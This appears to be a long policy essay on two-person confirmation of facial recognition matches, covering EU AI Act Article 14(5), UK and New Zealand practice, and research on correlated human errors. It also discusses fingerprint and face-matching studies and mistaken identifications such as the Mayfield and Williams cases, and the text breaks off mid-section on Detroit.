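### Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains a rule on confirmation by a second person. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 5 applies to the remote biometric identification systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. This includes searches of a watch list or photo database, but not a phone checking its owner's face.

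The organisation that uses such a system may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Those people must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". A natural person is a human being, so a second algorithm does not count.

*EU AI Act human oversight* takes competence to mean that the person can evaluate the system's output, and authority to mean that they can overrule the system without asking permission. The competence requirement is hard to meet for faces, because neither long service nor a short course reliably makes people better at matching them. Article 14 sets no minimum score on a face-matching test, so an organisation that chose its two confirmers by job title or course certificate might satisfy an inspector without having anyone who is good at the task.

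Article 14 requires oversight measures that the vendor builds into the system, specifies for the customer to carry out, or both. In systems of this kind, those measures must ensure the two-person check. A vendor could, for example, keep the button that alerts security staff locked until two people have logged in and confirmed the match.

The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law provides that applying it would be disproportionate. A police force, which can arrest people, may then act on one person's confirmation, while a stadium that can only turn someone away still needs two. The police system must still meet the other requirements of Article 14, including being designed to help overseers remain aware of automation bias.

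The rule has not started to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July, moved the start date for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems already on the market or in use by then, the Act applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A stadium that installs a system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid the two-person rule indefinitely. But vendors and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the designs of those systems don't change.

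### What "separately" demands

Suppose two guards at a stadium receive an alert about a banned fan. They look at one screen together, the first says "that's him", the second nods, and the first clicks "confirm". It is hard to call this separate confirmation, because the guards decided together and the system recorded one answer.

Now suppose the second guard also logs in and clicks "confirm" after nodding. The log contains two answers, although she may not have compared the faces at all. Recital 73 of the Act, which explains the rule, offers some support for treating this as enough. According to the copy published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, it could be sufficient for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs. Under the recital, the two people may belong to the same organisation or different ones, one of them may be the system's operator, and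 the requirement should not cause unnecessary burdens or delays.

But a log entry does not prove that a guard verified the match. Article 14(5) requires both people to have "verified and confirmed" the identification, and a guard who clicks because her colleague nodded has not verified it. The better reading is that each guard has to compare the faces. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles, and this recital also calls the rule an "enhanced human oversight requirement" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A second click would add very little oversight if only one guard had compared the faces.

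Neither Article 14(5) nor the recital requires the first guard's answer to be hidden from the second, although separate decisions are worth more if they are also independent. A guard who sees her colleague's tick, compares the faces herself and then agrees has probably met the requirement. The rule also doesn't require anyone to hide the software's score.

Regulators will find it difficult to check even the moderate reading. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. Time stamps would give some indication, since a second person who regularly confirms within half a second of the first is not comparing faces. The European Commission must also issue guidelines on this part of the Act, and it could use them to say whether the second person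 may see the first person's answer.

### Bridges and the "human failsafe"

British judges have considered what a second person adds to a live search, although the Act does not govern UK police. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over two deployments in 2017 and 2018. At the time, an operator compared each alert with the watch-list picture and could pass the alert to officers nearby.

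The High Court rejected his claim in 2019. In its judgment, available from the National Archives, the court called the use of the human eye "an important safeguard". It also recorded the force's claim that the officers on the street made their own assessment and intervened only if satisfied that the person might be the one they wanted. This is a lower standard than confirmation, because an officer who thinks someone may be the wanted person can stop him to find out, without deciding that the faces match.

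Bridges appealed and won on three of his five grounds. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal described the arrangement as a "human failsafe", in which two people, including at least one police officer, must decide to act on the match. The court held that this did not satisfy the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies may affect different groups.

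The judges gave three reasons. The duty concerns the process a public body follows, not the substance of its decisions. Humans also make mistakes, particularly in identifying people they have never seen before, which is why judges in criminal trials warn juries about such evidence. Finally, Bridges had complained that the force never found out whether its software was biased, and a human check did not answer that complaint. The court did not decide whether two people catch more errors than one, but its ruling means that a force cannot use human checks instead of testing its software.

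The case also gives some evidence of how the checks worked on 21 December 2017, when the system reported ten possible matches in Cardiff, two of them wrong. Nobody intervened on one of the wrong matches, either because an officer rejected the alert or because nobody reached the person in time. On the other, officers stopped or approached the wrong person despite both checks.

A review by PC Dominic Edgell, which the force submitted as evidence, shows why a force should log rejected alerts. From mid-2017 to June 2018 the system raised 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. Of the 102 alerts for women, 84 were false, and a number of these pointed mainly to two women on the watch list. The software's supplier calls such a person a "lamb", someone whose features are so generic that many faces match them. An operator who knows that a picture has already set off a dozen false alerts has good reason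 to doubt the next one. With a log, a colleague who has just started her shift can learn this too, without learning what anyone thinks of the current alert.

### Who decides in UK live searches today

Immigration Enforcement has the clearest two-person procedure among the current UK examples. A police officer operates the equipment and reviews each alert. If he considers it a match, he refers it to an immigration officer, who reviews it too. If the immigration officer agrees, a third officer receives a description of the person, approaches them and establishes their identity, nationality and immigration status.

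Two people from different organisations therefore compare the faces, and either can stop the process. But the immigration officer sees only alerts that the police officer has already accepted, so she knows the match has been accepted when she makes her own decision. Elsewhere, the same Home Office procedures require the third officer, who engages with the person, to be satisfied that there is a match. An officer who has received only a description, such as a man in a red coat, can check the coat but cannot compare the faces.

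The operator's log should contain his assessment of each alert, the decision on whether to engage and the outcome. The Home Office does not list the immigration officer's judgement of the faces as a separate entry. If the log omits it, nobody can count how often the officer disagreed with the operator.

The agency's general policy is looser than this procedure. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy* defines "adjudication" as an engagement officer's assessment of an alert, with support from the operator "as needed". A colleague's help may improve the officer's decision, but it doesn't count as a separate decision.

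The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a pilot in part of the rail network, describes the operator or the engagement officer reviewing the alert and deciding whether to engage. Under that wording, one person is enough, though two may well look in practice, since the operator often sits at a screen while someone else has to approach the passenger. A Metropolitan Police leaflet for the public likewise describes an officer at the scene deciding whether to speak to the person.

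London's results show that having an officer at the scene does not always prevent mistaken stops. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* gives the force's account of its ten false alerts in the year to September 2025. Officers spoke briefly to six of the people, did not stop the other four, and arrested none of them. In the six stops, no check on the faces prevented the stop, though the conversation or an identity check prevented anything worse. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the four who were not stopped may include people whom officers didn't reach.

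### The investigator as second person

In searches of the Police National Database, the investigating officer reviews the operator's match, so two people are supposed to look at the faces. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) describes a similar sequence for the new national service, in which trained operators will decide on the software's suggestions before an investigator takes over.

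However, the investigator is badly placed to judge the match independently. He receives a match that a specialist has already confirmed, and he may have less training in comparing faces than she does. He also wants to solve the case and may know that the suspect has a record for similar crimes. If he doubts the match, he has to trust his own impression over hers to act on that doubt.

The investigator is much better placed to look for corroboration. He can find out whether the suspect was in prison that day, had his phone near the scene or owns the jacket in the picture. A force that wanted second-person confirmation could have another trained operator check the faces before the match reached the investigator, who could then concentrate on this other evidence.

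| Procedure | Who compares the faces | Does the second person decide afresh? |
|---|---|---|
| South Wales live search, 2017–19 | Operator, then street officer | Partly: the officer knows the operator's answer and needs to think only that the person may be the one sought |
| Immigration Enforcement at ports | Police officer, then immigration officer | Partly: she compares the faces but knows his answer |
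| British Transport Police pilot | Operator or engagement officer | The process does not require a second person |
| Police National Database | Operator, then investigating officer | Hardly: he knows her answer and the rest of the case |

None of these procedures is blind. Specialist units could arrange blind checks more easily, because they have several trained people and usually more time. The Dutch police and the FBI both use specialist staff to review the results of retrospective searches. Such a unit provides second-person confirmation if one examiner picks a face and another compares it without knowing that choice. If the investigator simply trusts the first examiner's choice, a more skilled person has picked the face, but no second person has confirmed it. Detroit and New Zealand also have two-person rules, of differing strictness, which were introduced after mistaken identifications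 or a shop trial.

### The UK law announced in November 2026

The UK government plans to replace what it calls a patchwork of legal requirements. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), an announcement of 4 November, promises a law requiring police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence. It also promises independent testing of the technology for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the policing minister said in October that the Police Reform Bill would introduce the framework.

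The announcement does not mention a two-person rule. Its only reference to who decides describes a single officer. Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, welcomes "a real police officer making the final decision a human one".

Two planned codes of practice could still require a second person to confirm a match. The government and the watchdog will write a legal code for police, and there will be a separate code for businesses, including shops. Participants in the public consultation asked for regular audits and specialised training in handling misidentifications, Biometric Update reports. If the drafters do require a second person, they will have to decide whether that person may know the first person's answer, which Article 14(5) leaves open.

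## The argument for a second confirmer, premise by premise

The argument for requiring two confirmations has four premises:

1. One operator working alone confirms too many false matches.
2. A second person's mistakes are at least partly independent of the operator's.
3. The second person has the time, skill and authority to refuse.
4. The false matches avoided outweigh the delay and the true matches lost.

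The argument depends on all four premises. A second confirmer who makes exactly the same mistakes as the operator adds only delay, and so does one who is more perceptive but never dares to contradict the operator.

### One operator's mistakes

Laboratory results support the claim that one operator confirms too many false matches. In the candidate-list experiment, participants picked a stranger from about half the lists that did not contain the right person. Ability also varies so much that a force may not know how good its operator is. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested three groups of face specialists, and each included at least one person who did worse than the typical student.

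London's live system produced only ten false alerts in a year, so an operator who approved every alert would have confirmed ten false matches among more than 2,000 true ones. This is a fair objection to requiring a second confirmer where the software is good and the watch list is short. It doesn't apply to retrospective searches, in which nearly every face the operator looks at belongs to someone other than the person sought.

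### When two people make the same mistake

Suppose each of two people confirms a share p of the false matches they see. If their errors are unrelated, both will confirm the same false match with probability p². If their errors are related, the probability is higher:

chance that both confirm = p² + rp(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when one person's mistake tells you nothing about the other's and 1 when they always make the same mistakes. The term rp(1 − p) is the extra overlap beyond what chance would produce. If each person confirms 20 per cent of false matches, the results are:

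| r | False matches that both confirm | Share of the operator's false matches that the second person stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | none |

Two operators can make correlated errors without influencing each other. For example, 100 false matches might include 80 pairs of people who look vaguely alike and 20 pairs of close lookalikes. If each operator confirms 5 per cent of the vague resemblances and 80 per cent of the lookalikes, each confirms 4 + 16 = 20 false matches. If they judge every pair separately, both will confirm about 13 of the 100, nearly all of them lookalikes, and the correlation between their errors (r) will be 0.56.

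Blind confirmation is therefore only a partial solution, because it stops one operator from copying the other but both still see the same resemblance. Searching a large database makes this worse because it selects lookalikes. If every false match it returned were a lookalike, the two operators' errors would no longer be correlated in this example, but each operator would confirm 80 of every 100 false matches, and both would confirm the same 64.

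UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes the misidentification of Steve Talley, whom US police arrested after a series of bank robberies in 2014 and held for almost two months. His estranged ex-wife had identified him in CCTV footage, and an FBI facial examiner later supported her identification. Both were wrong, although she knew his face and the examiner had professional training. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that two people can make the same mistake even when they reach their judgements in different ways.

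### What happens when people pool their answers

The usual evidence that two people are better than one comes from studies that combine the answers of pairs or crowds of people who took the same face-matching test and compare the result with the average individual score. White, Burton and others reported in 2013 that crowds did about 20 per cent better than individuals. In a crowd of 20, a majority vote gives the right answer even if eight people are wrong, so voting improves accuracy as long as most people don't usually get the same pairs of faces wrong.

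Pairs also do better than individuals. Dowsett and Burton found this in 2015 with people who worked together, and later researchers found gains of similar size when they averaged the answers of two people who had never met. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to require discussion.

Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, report enough detail to test what this means for a two-person rule. In their second experiment, 83 people judged the same 80 pairs of faces once a week for three weeks, using a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". The researchers then averaged the ratings of every possible pair of participants, taking one person's answers from the first week and the other's from the second.

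Averaging two people's answers differs from requiring both to confirm a match. If one person answers "definitely same" and the other "probably different", the average is "same", but under a two-person rule the second answer would have blocked the match. The last row of the table shows the estimated results of such a rule for the same people.

| Who decides | False matches | True matches confirmed |
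|---|---|---|
| One person, average of the first two weeks | 23% | 84% |
| Two people's ratings, averaged | 18.5% | 87% |
| Both must answer "same" (estimate, r = 0.2) | about 9% | about 73% |

Averaging people's judgements reduced both false matches and missed matches. Requiring two people to agree would probably have removed more of the false matches, but it would also have rejected many true ones. Crowd studies show that a second opinion contains useful information, but they did not test giving the second person a veto.

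The value of r in the last row is a rough estimate. Two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.51, but that figure can't be used directly in the formula because it reflects right answers as well as wrong ones. If two people were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, their yes-or-no answers would still have a correlation of 0.36, because both would usually give the right answer. If the ratings behave like yes-or-no answers, removing this effect leaves an r of about 0.2. This would be encouraging, but the participants were members of the public taking a standard test. None of these experiments measured r for the false matches that a police search selects.

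Part of the gain from a second confirmer comes from judging the faces twice. When Carragher and Hancock averaged one person's answers from two different weeks, accuracy rose from about 80 per cent to 82 per cent. Averaging two different people's answers raised it to 84 per cent. In their first experiment, where people took the test three times in one session, participants changed their answers at least once on 36 per cent of the different-person pairs. A small force with only one trained operator could therefore get some of the benefit by asking that operator to judge the faces again later, without seeing the first answer.

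*Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) reports that averaging two people's judgements helps less as the gap between their abilities grows, with a correlation of −0.70 across more than 16,000 pairings. If the gap is large enough, the better person would do better alone. A weak partner causes a different problem under a two-person rule, because someone who rejects faces almost at random will block true matches as readily as false ones. Selecting able people and combining their answers can work together. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* found only modest gains from selection, and further gains from combining the answers of those selected.

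### An examiner, a colleague or an algorithm

Phillips and colleagues compared two ways of helping a facial examiner, by adding another examiner or by adding an algorithm. Their test had 20 pairs of faces, chosen because both people and software found them hard. The professionals had three months and could use their own laboratories' tools. Every participant rated each pair on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings of randomly chosen members of each group.

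The scores below use the same measure as the European proficiency test, on which guessing gives 50.

| Group | Typical score alone | Typical score when combined |
|---|---|---|
| 57 facial examiners | 93 | 100 with four people |
| 30 facial reviewers, who make faster comparisons | 87 | 93 with two, 98 with ten |
| 13 super-recognisers | 83 | 98 with two, 100 with three |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 76 | 94 with seven, 97 with ten |
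| 31 students | 68 | 88 with ten |

A second super-recogniser raised the typical score by 15 points, and a second reviewer raised it by six. One possible reason for the difference is that super-recognisers make more varied mistakes. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners agree with one another more than super-recognisers do. But the examiners may have agreed more because more of them were right, and 13 super-recognisers are too few to show which explanation is correct.

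The four algorithms in the study dated from 2015 to 2017 and scored 68, 76, 85 and 96. One examiner combined with the best algorithm typically scored 100, significantly better than two examiners combined. The algorithm that scored 76 did no better on its own than a fingerprint examiner with no training in faces, yet combining it with a facial examiner helped about as much as adding a second facial examiner, who would typically have scored 93 alone. This is probably because software and people make different mistakes. Adding the weakest algorithm to an examiner didn't improve the result.

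In NIST's announcement of the study, Phillips concluded that the best results come from combining one examiner with one top algorithm. Taken at face value, this favours spending money on better use of the algorithm instead of a second confirmer's salary, but several reasons call for care before applying it to a police search.

The most serious problem is that the operator in a police search is looking at a face because an algorithm gave it a high score, so adding that score to his judgement counts the same evidence twice. In the experiment, the algorithms compared pairs of faces that they had not picked out of a database. To get the same benefit, a police force would need to have a second, different algorithm compare the two pictures. Even that might not help with the closest lookalikes, which can fool several algorithms at once.

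The examiners also never saw the algorithm's score. The researchers converted it to the same scale as the human ratings and averaged the two. Operators who see a machine's answer before deciding tend to overrule correct answers and follow wrong ones. To copy the experiment, a force would have to record the operator's rating first, then use a formula to combine it with the algorithm's score.

A perfect score on 20 pairs can't show how often a team would make a rare mistake. The study did not test the combination in real casework, and NIST says nobody was using it there at the time.

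So the result is a good reason to add an independent algorithm to a retrospective search, where another comparison requires almost no extra resources, but a weaker reason to leave out the second person. Two examiners together were still more accurate than one, and the experiment did not test whether anyone had the power to stop an arrest.

### Fingerprints as a test of independence

Fingerprint examiners have long checked each other's work, and researchers have measured how often a second examiner repeats the first one's mistakes. Like operators in a retrospective face search, the examiners judge candidates that software has picked from a large database.

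The main evidence is a black-box study by Ulery and colleagues, which measured examiners' answers but not how they reached them. The fingerprints were meant to be as difficult as those from a search of more than 58 million people. Five examiners declared false matches, giving a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent, and examiners missed 7.5 per cent of true matches. According to the abstract quoted in *The Accuracy of Fingerprint Identification in Criminal Cases*, other participants who independently examined the same prints caught every false match and most of the missed true matches.

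A follow-up, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, allows an estimate of r for missed matches. The examiners who took part in the retest had originally missed 8.8 per cent of matches. When one examiner had missed a match, a blind second examiner would also miss it 19 per cent of the time. If the errors were unrelated, that figure would be 8.8 per cent. Assuming both examiners are equally good, the formula gives an r of about 0.11. In practice, a few weak examiners make a large share of the errors, which helps the second check because a colleague chosen at random is usually better than the person who made the mistake.

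The fact that second examiners caught every false match is weaker evidence than it seems. If they repeated 30 per cent of such errors, and each of five false matches went to a single second examiner, they would still catch all five about one time in six. A false match between two exceptionally similar prints, the kind that would mislead several people, may also be too rare to turn up in a test.

Fingerprint examiners are also far more cautious about declaring a match than the participants in the face experiments were. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* reports that a later study of palm prints found the same imbalance, with 0.7 per cent false matches and 9.5 per cent missed ones. A face operator who wrongly confirms one stranger in five leaves his colleague different errors to catch than a fingerprint examiner does.

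These studies simulated blind checks, which many laboratories don't use. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, a June 2026 paper, calls informed checks "worse than ineffective" because they give the impression that a second examiner reached the same conclusion independently. It quotes an examiner who declared a false match in a proficiency test. He explained that a qualified colleague who knew his conclusion had verified the match and agreed without further discussion.

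The same paper describes a European study of firearms casework, in which the odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when he didn't know the first one's conclusion. If blind examiners disagreed in 10 per cent of cases, for example, those who knew the first conclusion would disagree in only about 2 per cent. A second examiner who almost never disagrees can't be catching many mistakes, though some of the extra disagreements by blind examiners may be with correct conclusions.

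### The Mayfield identification

A fingerprint error from 2004 shows that several examiners can endorse the same false match. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reports that after the Madrid bombings that March, Spanish police found a bag of detonators and asked the FBI to help identify a fingerprint on it. An FBI examiner named Green matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Forejustice's *That's Not My Fingerprint, Your Honor* reports that Mayfield was the fourth candidate the FBI's computer had returned, and that two more examiners verified the match.

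FBI agents watched Mayfield around the clock, searched his home and office, and arrested him. The FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May, after Spanish police had matched the print to an Algerian man.

The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) investigated how this happened. Its list of primary causes starts with the unusual similarity of the two prints and also includes bias from Mayfield's known prints, reliance on extremely tiny details and inadequate explanations for visible differences. The DOJ OIG also reports the findings of a panel of experts, which blamed a failure to follow the steps of examination and verification properly.

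Green told the DOJ OIG that when he made the identification he knew only an FBI number and which finger the print came from, and the candidate list gave no names. If so, he did not know that Mayfield had converted to Islam and had represented a terrorism suspect, so prejudice did not cause the error and hiding Mayfield's biography from him would not have prevented it. A search of a huge database had found a print that closely resembled the real one, and the resemblance misled Green and the two people who checked his work.

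Knowing who Mayfield was may have made the FBI less likely to correct its mistake later. One examiner admitted that if the match had been to somebody like the "Maytag repairman", a character from American washing machine advertisements, the laboratory might have looked at it again more sceptically and caught the error. The Spanish police reported a negative result on 13 April. The FBI had this contrary opinion for nearly six weeks, but no rule required anybody to act on it. The DOJ OIG counts the failure to re-examine the print after the Spanish report among the primary causes of the error.

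A supporter of second-person confirmation can fairly say that Mayfield's case shows the failure of bad checks rather than of a good system. The two verifiers were checking a match that Green had already declared, and ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* quotes the official conclusion that a more rigorous examination could have prevented the error. The black-box results suggest that blind examiners would have had a better chance of catching it. But the most important cause was the similarity of the prints, which blind examiners would also have faced. An operator who finds a close lookalike in a face database has the same problem, usually with a worse image.

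### Whether the second person really checks

The formula assumes that each person works as hard in a pair as alone. Psychologists have found that people sometimes try less hard in teams, an effect they call social loafing. It is most likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, or when a teammate already seems to be doing the job well, and both conditions are common in double checks.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner, and expected only the team's result to count, checked the system less often and found 25 per cent fewer of its failures than people working alone. Two partners together found no more failures than one person alone.

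If that loss applied in the earlier example, an operator who catches 80 per cent of false matches alone would catch 60 per cent with a partner, so p would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. The pair would then confirm 16 per cent of false matches if their errors were unrelated, instead of the expected 4 per cent. With an r of 0.5, they would confirm 28 per cent, which is worse than the 20 per cent one operator would confirm alone.

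Monitoring a simulated plant differs from face matching, and later experiments found smaller losses or none. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to find a rare letter E hidden in images that resembled mammograms. A team got credit if either person found the letter. A veto on false alerts works similarly, since only one person needs to notice that something is wrong.

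In the first of the two experiments, neither partner saw the other's answers, and neither searched less carefully. People working alone found 40 per cent of the letters and the pairs found 71 per cent, slightly more than the 65 per cent that two independent people should find. The pairs also marked more places where there was no letter, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6. In a face search, the equivalent mistake would be rejecting a true match.

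In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The program generated these marks, which were always correct and stopped appearing in the last quarter of the test. The second inspectors spent less time on each image than the first inspectors (7.0 seconds compared with 8.9), but they did not do significantly worse than people working alone, even after the marks stopped.

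This result is more favourable to informed checks than the fingerprint researchers would expect. However, Cymek also describes an earlier chemical-plant experiment in which second checkers who could see a reliable partner's decisions reduced their effort considerably, while blind ones did not. Its participants had other tasks at the same time, and she suggests that the heavier workload may explain why the two experiments differed. A second confirmer who also has to answer the radio and watch other screens may therefore be more likely to reduce their effort than one who only compares faces.

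Loss of attention can be hard to detect. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected them. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the test and then missed five. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet they spent as long on the pictures, looked at as much of each board and said they had tried as hard.

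The partner here was a robot, so the result applies most directly to the first operator, who works after the software. But it also gives a reason not to rely on time stamps to check a second person's work, since someone can look at the screen for ten seconds without comparing the images.

Individual feedback seems to help. In the 2018 experiments, the loss of effort disappeared when people expected to hear how they had personally performed, and the pairs then did better than individuals. Police forces can't easily give such feedback on real cases, because they often don't learn whether a match was correct, but they can give it on planted false matches.

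An attentive second confirmer is useful only if free to disagree with the first. Cymek summarises interview studies of hospital medication checks, which found that staff skip double checks under time pressure and tend to defer to authority. The firearms study found the same deference, since knowing the first examiner's conclusion had more effect when that examiner had higher professional status. Rank would be a poor reason to defer in face matching, because longer service doesn't bring greater accuracy.

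The choice of second confirmer also depends on the time available. A slow, careful examiner is well suited to hold a veto over an arrest, but a live search needs somebody who is good at quick comparisons. That suggests using super-recognisers, although Towler and colleagues found that they lean towards answering "same person".

### What two confirmations cost

A second veto stops true matches as well as false ones. If two people each confirm 90 per cent of true matches and their errors are unrelated, both will confirm only 81 per cent. If their errors are correlated with an r of 0.5, the figure is 85.5 per cent. Correlated errors therefore mean that the second confirmer stops fewer additional matches, both true and false.

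Telling one operator to be stricter also reduces the number of false matches confirmed, and it costs less than adding a second confirmer. Signal detection theory provides a way to compare the two policies. Suppose an operator confirms 90 per cent of true matches and 20 per cent of false ones, then raises his standard until he confirms as few false matches as the pair would.

| Policy | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed |
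|---|---|---|
| One operator, usual standard | 20% | 90% |
| Two people, r = 0 | 4% | 81% |
| One stricter operator | 4% | 65% |
| Two people, r = 0.5 | 12% | 85.5% |
| One stricter operator | 12% | 83% |

If the two people's errors are unrelated, a second person is worth having, because the pair keeps 16 more of every 100 true matches than a single, stricter operator would. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.5, the advantage shrinks to two or three. The second person then mostly adds caution, which the force could get by having one operator apply a stricter standard. The calculation assumes that the operator can adjust his standard precisely, which is doubtful, but it shows why independence matters more than the number of people who sign the form.

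Whether the exchange is worthwhile also depends on how many false matches reach the operator. The next table applies the same invented pair, with an r of 0.5, to two sets of London figures. For the early trials, the true alerts are those for the eight people whom officers correctly identified, which assumes that the operators were right about every alert they rejected.

| | True alerts | False alerts | False confirmations avoided | True matches lost |
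|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early London trials | 8 | 30 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| London, 2024–25 | 2,067 | 10 | 0.8 | 93 |

In the early trials, a second confirmer would have prevented about six false confirmations for every true match lost. In 2024–25, a second confirmer would have lost the force more than a hundred true matches for each false confirmation prevented. Anyone who supports the rule in both cases has to believe that a mistaken stop is over a hundred times as bad as letting a listed person walk past. That isn't absurd if the listed person is wanted for something minor and the mistaken stop involves handcuffs, but it is harder to defend when most mistaken stops end after a short conversation and some of the people on the list are dangerous.

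Real operators who see so few false alerts might confirm nearly all the true ones, which would reduce the losses, but they might also confirm most of the false ones. Delay would add to the losses, since some people will be gone before both operators decide.

The case for the rule is much stronger in retrospective searches, because nobody is walking away, most candidates are strangers, and a false match can lead to an arrest. If Police Scotland's operators were cautious and confirmed a stranger in only 2 per cent of the sets that don't contain the right person, the force's estimated 2,100 sets of results would still produce about 42 false confirmations a year, alongside its 57 useful matches. With an r of 0.5, a second person would stop about 20 of the false confirmations but also reject about three of the useful matches. She would check only the 99 faces that the first operator had confirmed,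 which would take about 43 hours a year at the examiners' pace of 26 minutes each.

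## Where human confirmation has failed

All these estimates assume that a second person actually compares the faces. In a supermarket trial in New Zealand, the rules required two people to compare the faces, but staff still confronted the wrong customers.

### Two checkers in New Zealand's supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket cooperative, ran live searches in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Each store had its own watch list of people who had been violent or caused other serious harm. Two trained staff had to verify an alert before anyone acted on it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner, New Zealand's privacy regulator, gave feedback on the safeguards and held an inquiry into the trial.

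The cameras made about 226 million scans, including repeat scans of the same people, and the software raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of them. For some of the other 534, the records don't show what staff decided, so they can't all be counted as false matches that staff caught.

Staff approached someone in response to about half of the alerts, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*, which summarises an evaluation by the analytics firm Scarlatti. In nine cases they approached the wrong person, and they asked two of the nine to leave.

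Other counts differ. In September 2024, 1News' *Foodstuffs claims success in facial recognition trial* reported the company's early figures of one misidentification and four customers whom staff identified only by speaking to them. The regulator's report gives a higher number, which Sagen quotes in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical post for a civil liberties group.

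| Source of the count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Foodstuffs, September 2024 | One misidentification and four uncertain identities | 5 |
| Scarlatti's evaluation | Wrong people approached | 9 |
| Privacy Commissioner | Approaches without two checks, or to the wrong person | up to 13 |
| Privacy Commissioner | Alerts with unclear or incomplete notes | 104 |

Sagen adds the last two rows together to get 117 potential failures. A missing note is not evidence of a mistake, so 117 is an upper limit and probably far too high. But because 104 records are incomplete, the company can't show that the true number was only nine or 13.

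The company also says it got alerts right more than 98 per cent of the time. That figure cannot be the share of alerts that staff confirmed, which was 69 per cent. The relevant figure for a customer is the share of approaches that were mistakes. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* made this point about the early figures, dividing five mistakes by about 875 approaches to get 1 in 175. With nine mistakes, the rate is about 1 in 97.

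Foodstuffs attributes all nine mistakes to a failure in the human process, a description that covers several problems. In some of the 13 cases, staff may have approached a customer without two people having checked the match. A second confirmer, blind or not, might have prevented those mistakes. In others, the watch-list picture may have been too poor for anyone to judge. According to Sagen, the regulator named the failure to check for low-quality images as one of four causes of a serious misidentification, and said the company should have checked the images before the trial began. Two people who compare a customer with the same bad picture are likely to make the same mistake, even if neither knows the other's answer.

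One of the people wrongly approached was a woman in Rotorua, whom staff mistook for a thief and told to leave. Foodstuffs apologised and called it a "genuine case of human error". iStart's *Fighting violence with facial recognition* reports that she took the case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, claiming that the technology is discriminatory. The trial's figures can't show whether Māori customers were misidentified more often, because Foodstuffs did not record the ethnicity of the people it misidentified.

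During the trial, the company raised the threshold from 90 to 92.5 per cent. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner describes this figure as the likelihood that the images match, which is the usual misreading of a similarity score. The inquiry report, as quoted by Biometric Update, says the increase followed two harmful misidentifications and that there were none after the changes. But the company also gave staff more training and changed the verification process, so the higher threshold may not be the reason. Two incidents are also too few to show that the risk fell.

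The regulator found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act, and Scarlatti estimated that it prevented about 100 serious incidents. Scarlatti also thought the technology had most likely increased the number of people wrongly approached, because staff approached more people overall.

The current rules are stricter. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets the threshold at 93 per cent and allows staff to act only if two authorised people find the faces "reasonably identical". Two people must also check each new watch-list entry, and their check covers picture quality, which is one known cause of error. However, the procedure does not require the second confirmation to be blind.

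The checks are also hard to audit, because the system deletes the customer's image at midnight and sends the company a record of the alert without the picture. An auditor can see that staff confirmed a match, but can't tell whether the faces looked alike unless the store's separate CCTV recording still exists. Deleting the image protects the customer's privacy but removes evidence that could help a customer who complains.

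### Detroit's second examiner

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018, and held him for about 30 hours. A facial-recognition search with a still from the shop's security video had returned an old driving licence photograph of him. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had seen the thief only in the video.

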